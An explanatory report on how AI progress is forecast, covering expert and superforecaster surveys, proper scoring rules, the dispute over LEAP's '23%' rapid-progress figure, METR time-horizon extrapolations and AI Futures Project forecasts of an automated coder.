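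After four months of discussion, the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts had hardly moved closer together. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

This is evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. But the tournament couldn't show that either side was wrong, because nothing that happened in those four months would settle a question about 2100. Participants could also earn the reward for predicting the other side's view without adopting that view.

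The subject probably also affected how much forecasters agreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found that superforecasters and experts largely agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress, even though its members had held no debates. For most of LEAP's questions, such as those on investment or electricity use, past figures give everyone a similar starting point, but there are no such figures for human extinction.

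### Scores that reward honest answers

A proper scoring rule is a score on which forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, for events that either happen or don't:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails.

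Suppose this person's true belief is q, but they may report any number p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q and the squared difference is zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound confident raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

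Someone who always forecasts 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, a useful baseline for reading published scores. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard as of October 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, which was better than the median member of the public.

Forecasts of quantities need a different rule. For a quantile τ, such as 0.25 for the 25th percentile, the quantile score (also called pinball loss) compares the forecast x with the outcome y:

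- if y is at or above x, the loss is τ(y − x);
- if y is below x, the loss is (1 − τ)(x − y).

Suppose a forecaster's 25th percentile for the share of taxi trips in driverless cars is 10%. If the share turns out to be 18%, the loss is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If it turns out to be 2%, the loss is 0.75 × 8 = 6. The loss for an eight-point miss is three times as large when the forecast is too high, which gives forecasters a reason to choose a value that the outcome will probably exceed.

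The balance is right at the true quantile. Let F(x) be the forecaster's own probability that the outcome will fall below x. Raising x by a small amount d adds (1 − τ)d to the loss if the outcome is below x, and saves τd if it is above. The expected change is

d[(1 − τ)F(x) − τ(1 − F(x))] = d[F(x) − τ]

Raising the answer x reduces the expected loss while F(x) is less than τ and increases it after that. The best answer is therefore the value at which F(x) equals τ, which is the forecaster's true quantile.

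A prize can undo the incentive to report honestly, even when the score is proper. Suppose ten people all believe an event is 70% likely, and the best score on that one question wins $1,000. If everyone reports 70%, they tie and share the money. But if one person reports 100%, that person has a 70% chance of winning all of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges in a footnote that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Repeated exaggeration usually ruins a forecaster's total score, so spreading a prize over many questions weakens the temptation but doesn't remove it.

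### What LEAP's members do each month

LEAP sends its members five or six questions a month, which it expects to take 30 to 40 minutes. For each question, members read some background, the past data and the resolution criteria, then enter numerical forecasts and explain them in writing. They can change their answers for a short time after a survey comes out. The analysts discard a forecast if its 25th percentile is above its median.

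The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and pays superforecasters half as much. Members of the public get $8 per survey. Despite the lower pay, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey over the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. These flat payments get people to take part, but they don't depend on how careful the answers are.

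LEAP awards prizes for accuracy. It scores probabilities with the Brier score, percentiles with the quantile score, and single estimates of a quantity with squared error. Squared error rewards people for reporting the average of the outcomes they consider possible, which became important in the dispute over LEAP's scenarios. LEAP also awards prizes for good explanations, which people and language models judge together. The institute keeps the criteria secret so that forecasters can't tailor their explanations to them.

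Members don't debate as they did in the XPT, but they can compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results. The institute plans to repeat some questions every year. In its eighth survey, it returned for the first time to a topic from the first survey, AI's impact on society by 2040. Comparisons over time are weaker when experts leave, and the number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second. It then fell by only 4%, so most of the loss may have come from people who tried one survey and left.

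### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus members discuss each question in the comments below it and can revise their forecasts whenever someone makes a good point. The community forecast is a weighted median of each member's latest forecast. Metaculus numbers these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest) and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n.

With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the 50th. With 2,000 forecasters, the oldest 1,600 forecasts together carry less than 1% of the weight. This weighting keeps the median up to date, but it also means that far fewer people determine the result than are counted on the page. A few hundred newcomers with different opinions can move the median even if nobody else has changed their mind.

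Changes in the forecast dates for AGI are hard to interpret. On the harder of Metaculus's two questions about general AI, whose criteria include assembling a model car, the median moved from about 2031 at the start of 2025 to about 2033 at the end. Some of the delay is because a year passed without the milestone, and new forecasters may account for some of the rest.

Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which is also proper. In its simplest version for yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened gets

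100 × (1 + log₂ p)

points, and higher is better. A forecast of 50% earns nothing either way. A forecast of 90% earns about 85 points if the event happens and loses about 232 if it doesn't. The penalty has no limit as p approaches zero, so the rule punishes false certainty much more than the Brier score, whose worst value is 1. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, which rewards people for being right early. A separate peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, so that people don't gain by choosing easy ones.

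Rankings also depend on how many questions entrants answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. So everyone ahead of the bot had answered most of the questions, and the bot placed in the top 3% partly because it had too.

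### Questions that nobody can settle in time

Organisers cannot pay people today for being right about 2050. A promise to pay in 2050 is a weak incentive, since by then the forecaster may be dead or the organisation may have closed. Even a question about 2040 will resolve too late to help a government decide which forecasters to listen to now.

One way to assess long-range forecasters is to score them on questions that resolve sooner. LEAP includes some that resolved as early as the end of 2025, and its researchers want to know whether members who do well on those make different long-range forecasts. Good scores would identify people who follow AI closely and judge well how confident to be, but wouldn't prove that they can foresee developments 20 years away.

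Organisers can also score forecasts against other people's judgement before the outcome is known. In reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, forecasters earn rewards for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. Organisers can reward them as soon as the other group answers. If each group expects the other to work hard and reason well, forecasters' best prediction of the other group's median is their own best estimate of the truth.

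When forecasters are rewarded for predicting another group's answer, they may do best by giving a number they don't believe. Suppose Ana thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by 2050, but she expects the other group to say 10% because its members haven't read an important new result. She earns most by answering 10%, so her answer doesn't reflect what she knows. Organisers can ask for her own view separately, as the XPT did, but the reward doesn't apply to that answer, which is the one they most want.

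Reciprocal scoring is an intersubjective metric, meaning that it scores people by comparing their answers with those of others. Another such metric, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This gives people with unpopular views less reason to hide them, but the method is hard to explain to participants, who may not trust a payment they can't check.

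Intersubjective resolution settles a question according to what a panel later says. LEAP prefers hard data, but where data are missing, it plans to ask its members on the closing date for their best estimate of the true value. When a question has no measurable answer, such as how fast AI has progressed, the panel's opinion becomes the outcome, so forecasts can still be scored.

### The dispute over a "23% chance" of rapid progress

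LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional in 2025 and costs no more than that person's salary for the same working time.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | AI is at least as good as any freelancer |
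| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions | Quick improvements, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Do this anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

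Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate. In its report of 10 November 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected within days, partly because even the slow scenario seemed extremely optimistic. Bouchard put its chance of coming true by 2030 at well under 0.1%. Respondents had no slower option, and the label "slow" might have persuaded them to expect at least that much progress.

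Bouchard's best example is household robots. In the comments under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecast a reliable general household robot for mid-2032, and that a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robotics expected one around 2035. The objection is weaker for software. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was already completing about 80% of the three-hour tasks in METR's tests, so completing half of all eight-hour jobs by 2030 looks like a modest target.

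One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This defends the question as a way of sorting opinions into three groups, but it also means that a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects almost no progress or from someone who expects everything in the slow scenario. The 28% is therefore weak evidence of how much progress the experts expect. The author agreed that the institute should have mentioned the "best match" condition when it reported the results, and promised to add it.

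### When a share of votes equals a probability

Bouchard also objected that the 23% was respondents' prediction of a share of votes, which can differ greatly from the probability of the event being voted on. In an election, for example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, give or take two points, has a much better than 55% chance of winning. The Pew Research Center describes an experiment that tested how 4,151 people interpreted a projection for the same imaginary election, presented as either a vote share or a chance of winning.

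For LEAP's question, let p be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panellists they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share they expect to choose "rapid" if it isn't. The expected share is

S = pa + (1 − p)b

The table gives three invented respondents.

| | Probability of rapid progress (p) | Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share (S) |
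|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Carla | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Dev | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

All three should answer 23%, but only Ben's answer equals his probability of rapid progress, because he expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Carla thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't happen. Dev thinks it is quite likely but expects half of the panel to deny it even if it does. The expected share can also equal the probability by coincidence, when the expected number of panelists who wrongly reject "rapid" equals the expected number who wrongly choose it. For example, if p is 20%, a is 80% and b is 5%, the expected share is also 20%.

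Even a respondent who makes no mistakes needs to know how LEAP scores answers to choose the best one. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Under squared error, his best answer is 23%, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, even though he is certain that the share will not be 23%. If he gave the most likely share instead, he would answer 0%.

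After Bouchard failed to convince the institute, the blogger titotal took up the objection and published *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* on 6 December 2025. The post distinguishes three questions that the report mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The survey asked for the share, a footnote described the question about the most common choice, and the main text reported the result as the chance of rapid progress.

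Even a careful respondent would give different answers when asked how likely rapid progress is and how likely the panel is to choose "rapid". In one of titotal's examples, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, but would also choose "rapid" by mistake 20% of the time if progress were slower. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

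Many respondents may not have read the question carefully. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the task at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question. The answers don't show how many people entered their own probability of rapid progress, but if most did, the institute's original description was closer to what they meant than the question's wording was.

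The authors defended their choice of question on three grounds:

- Only a question with a definite outcome allows them to check accuracy, and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true.
- The panel's judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. Ezra Karger, one of the authors, imagined a stubborn panellist called Bob who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes would still produce something useful.
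- The report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and this question didn't change any of them.

titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable and that the rest of the report didn't depend on this one. But the answer about Bob's colleagues doesn't separate his view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the votes to go to "rapid" may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that everyone will recognise it, or may think that the panel will choose almost at random.

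The institute corrected its announcement on 25 November and the report by 2 December. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". This matches the question, but readers still don't learn how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, which is probably what they wanted to know.

titotal suggested asking for that probability directly and adding questions that can be scored, such as what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. Carla would then report 5% and 80%, and Dev 40% and 50%, so their disagreement about AI would be visible. The longer survey would take up more of the respondents' time, and the direct question would still have no agreed outcome on which to base a prize.

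## How automated coding and AI research are forecast from trends

To date a milestone by extending a measured trend, forecasters need a starting value, a growth rate and the level at which the milestone arrives. The starting value and past growth rate come from measurements, but forecasters have to judge whether the growth will continue and what level is enough.

The usual measure for automated coding is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR publishes time horizons, and the AI Futures Project bases forecasts on them.

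### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with every attempt scored by a program. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

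METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. If β is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon should complete about 86% of two-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

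Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

### From 12 hours to a year of work

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a horizon of one work-year is about 7.4 doublings away (log₂(2,000 / 12)). The date it would be reached depends on how long each doubling takes.

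METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the lead forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses a four-month doubling time.

| Doubling time | Basis | 167 hours (a work-month) | 2,000 hours (a work-year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
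| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

The forecast dates depend less on the starting time horizon than on how fast it doubles. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours instead of 12, every date moves later by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months. Switching from the fastest doubling rate to the slowest delays the date of a work-year horizon by more than two years.

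Published uncertainty ranges may leave much of this out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same work-month and work-year and gives a range for each date. The ranges show how much the dates vary with the choice of models, but not with the choice of tasks. The paper describes its dates as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues.

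### Choosing the trend after seeing the data

Someone who decides after seeing METR's chart that the real trend began in 2024 has chosen the rate that gives the earliest forecast date. When Kwa and colleagues first suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, they had only seven leading models from that period and expressed little confidence in the faster rate.

Later models were a fairer test of the faster trend, because their results could have returned to the old, slower one. According to the AI Futures Project, the new models that METR measured by early 2026 stayed on the faster trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, notes that the long-run rate implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

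The new measurements depended partly on the choice of tasks, however. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. For models since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

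Even a real acceleration may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes much of the slowdown it predicts to limits on scaling reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Developers have been spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on it, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large. In response to proposals for an S-shaped curve, METR says the data show no sign of slowing. It adds that when only the early part of such a curve is visible, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve yet, but it doesn't show that the growth will continue for another seven doublings.

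### Why the latest values are unreliable

METR estimates an AI system's time horizon as the task length at which the system fails about half the time. If the system completes nearly every task, there are few failures to base the estimate on, so it depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

The enlarged set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours. METR has timed people on only five of those and relies on estimates for the rest. Its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also posted a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

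METR has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's time horizon, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. This reasoning holds for the middle of the chart but is weaker for the newest models at the top, because the shortage of long tasks affects only them.

The longest task in the original set takes a person 30 hours, less than a sixtieth of a work-year. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show why extending the line so far is risky. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less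 improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Outside that region, difficulty rises fairly steadily, and the new method barely changes the results for the strongest systems. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the set should follow the same trend. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump from a week to a month within months. If month-long tasks are much harder, the horizon could stall even while the systems keep improving.

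### Half the time, on tidy tasks

An engineer's replacement would seem to need a success rate above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50% but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days. A fivefold difference is 2.3 doublings, so requiring 80% success delays a forecast date by about 7 months if horizons double every 89 days, or 15 months if they double every 196 days. METR can't measure a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects the same trend at 99% but has no data to confirm this.

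On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the last group, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably succeed. A system like this is useful to a software company that can tell which tasks belong to which group or can check the finished code cheaply.

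The tidiness of METR's tasks is a more serious problem. The tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier work, and a program can score them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, so METR may be measuring the kind of work at which AI improves fastest.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. The researchers also tested AI on real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make these changes than the code's maintainers did, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon may therefore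 correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

If messiness only shortens horizons by a constant factor, it delays the forecast dates by a fixed amount. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which would take roughly 10 months at METR's fastest rate and 21 at its slowest. But if horizons on messy work also grow more slowly, the delay increases with every doubling.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Results on real tasks are better evidence about jobs than benchmark results. However, four months is a short period, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

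*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations of public models, published on 20 November 2026. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a forecast based only on coding tasks could predict the automation of research too early.

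### How much is enough for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, which it defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, and the milestone requires only that AI is more valuable to the company's coding work than all its engineers together.

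Nobody knows what time horizon automated coding requires. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years, but in April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which is about six months at his rate of four months per doubling and about seven at the four and a half months that his co-author Eli Lifland uses.

The same update moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update reports no change to his required horizon. Both had previously estimated a doubling time of five and a half months, and their new, shorter estimate probably accounts for much of the shift.

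Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of about three hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.4 more doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would happen in about May 2029, too late for a mid-2028 forecast. The AI Futures Project gets earlier dates by allowing the doublings to speed up.

This assumption has a large effect. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and the first doubling takes four months (the percentages below are invented):

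| Each later doubling takes | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 22 months | Late 2027 |
| The same time | 30 months | Mid-2028 |
| 10% more time than the one before | 41 months | Mid-2029 |

In the first row, the doubling times add up to only 40 months, even with infinitely many doublings. The horizon would exceed any length by mid-2029, so the choice between a one-year and a three-year horizon would hardly matter. A small difference in the assumed acceleration can thus matter more than the rest of the forecast, and too few models have been measured so far to tell which row is right.

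### Forecasting from speed-up and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged both weaknesses, adding that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now also uses two other measures. Its preferred one is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters extend the growth of the uplift minus 1:

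u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the uplift today and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one estimate affects the forecast, counting from August 2026.

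| Estimates | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Requirement of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The changes come from evidence the project discusses. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' estimates had a geometric mean of 4. The requirement of 32 comes from the median case of the project's full model.

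The method's main advantage is that the required level matters much less than it does for time horizons. Its weakness is that nobody has a reliable figure for current uplift, and the growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure was the median for a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. The project's correction for Mythos Preview being unusually capable raises the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

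The other new measure is the leading AI developer's annual revenue. It has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess the company's revenue when it reaches the milestone. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

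All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his values for the full model.

### Speed-up from AI itself

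Faster coding doesn't speed up AI research by the same factor, since researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run. In November 2026 METR published a partly redacted study of overall progress at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.

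Forecasters who add such a speed-up to a recent trend can count it twice, because the trend already includes any help AI has given. The AI Futures Project found a similar mistake in its own model and corrected it in August. The code had treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, then added AI's contribution, which made the forecasts too early.

### The final adjustment

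The three August forecasters agreed to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Each adjusted the model's output for what they thought the model left out.

Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model's forecast. He narrowed his uncertainty a little and moved his date one month earlier, mainly because events seemed to be following his earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, at about three-quarters of its speed. Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had adjusted an older model's forecast in the same way, from December 2028 to 2030, for a similar but somewhat harder milestone, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January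 2035 to 80%.

Outsiders can't easily check these adjustments, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the model is complete. The project publishes the model's result next to the adjusted one, which at least shows how much of each forecast is personal judgement.

Overall, the August dates were slightly earlier than the April dates. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had not posted a newer timelines update on its blog, so its published forecasts don't reflect METR's November findings.

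### Asking researchers about automated research

Interviews show how researchers think automation would proceed, which a median date leaves out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers mostly expected AI to progress from assistant to independent developer, but disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems most capable of research for internal use. If they are right, forecasts based on public models will lag behind actual progress.

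LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, instead asked about measurable signs of whether AI would accelerate its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

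A reader's comment on the results suggests caution about the benchmark, because the hard set had only 15 problems and each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Even an accurate forecast of the score wouldn't show how much faster AI research would go. LEAP also asked when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, but such valuations depend on investors as well as on AI.

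The AI Impacts surveys address an "intelligence explosion" more directly, with three questions. One presents an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022 the median respondent saw an "about even chance" that this was broadly correct. The other two questions assume that HLMI already exists:

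| Median answers in 2022 | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Drawing a straight line between 20% at two years and 80% at 30 years gives about a 26% chance of a tenfold speed-up within five years of HLMI, roughly half of what the answer about the argument suggests. Respondents may have allowed for a delay between machines being able to do research and companies letting them do it. They may also have accepted that feedback "could" have this effect without expecting it to.

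Someone who held both 30-year medians would see at least a 20% chance that technology speeds up dramatically while AI is still not vastly better than people at every profession. That is possible if the speed-up comes late or some professions resist automation, but a decade of tenfold progress would equal a century at the old pace. Group medians don't have to match any one person's beliefs, so the inconsistency may not exist in individual answers. Quoting only the 80% would make researchers seem much more convinced of an intelligence explosion than quoting only the 20%.

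### Laboratory targets

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is close to Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, but OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, so the similarity isn't evidence for either date. OpenAI's milestone may also be harder than automated coding, because research includes choosing which problems to work on.

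OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its goals. In the same month, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outside forecasters could use the March 2028 target as a question, but they would need resolution criteria that don't depend on the company's announcement.

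Company researchers' private expectations are better evidence than a target. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to those who predict automated research even sooner than its own forecasters do. It reasons that if nobody at the companies believed an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The weight is limited because many other researchers expect automation to take longer.

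## How AI scientific discovery is forecast

People may need years to judge a scientific discovery, whereas a program can score a coding task within minutes. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system to suggest drugs, tests forty of its suggestions and finds one that shrinks tumours in mice. Nobody can measure how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Clinical trials will take about a decade to show whether the drug helps patients, and doctors may learn only later whether it was an important advance. To give a question about discovery a definite answer, forecasters have to find something they can count or someone whose verdict they will accept.

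LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, covered science and used both approaches. In one question, respondents forecast what share of physics, materials science and medicine papers in 2030 would have AI-related keywords in their abstracts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the share was 2–3% in each field in 2022. Researchers can repeat the count, but it doesn't distinguish papers that criticise AI from papers that use it to find a cure.

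### Solving or assisting

LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems, then unsolved, in 2000 and offered $1 million for the solution to each. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The answer is yes only if there are "credible reports by CMI", the Clay Mathematics Institute, "that a solution has been found", either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If AI only helped, a majority of five mathematicians in the field must also agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The median expert gave a 60% chance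 of a yes, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%.

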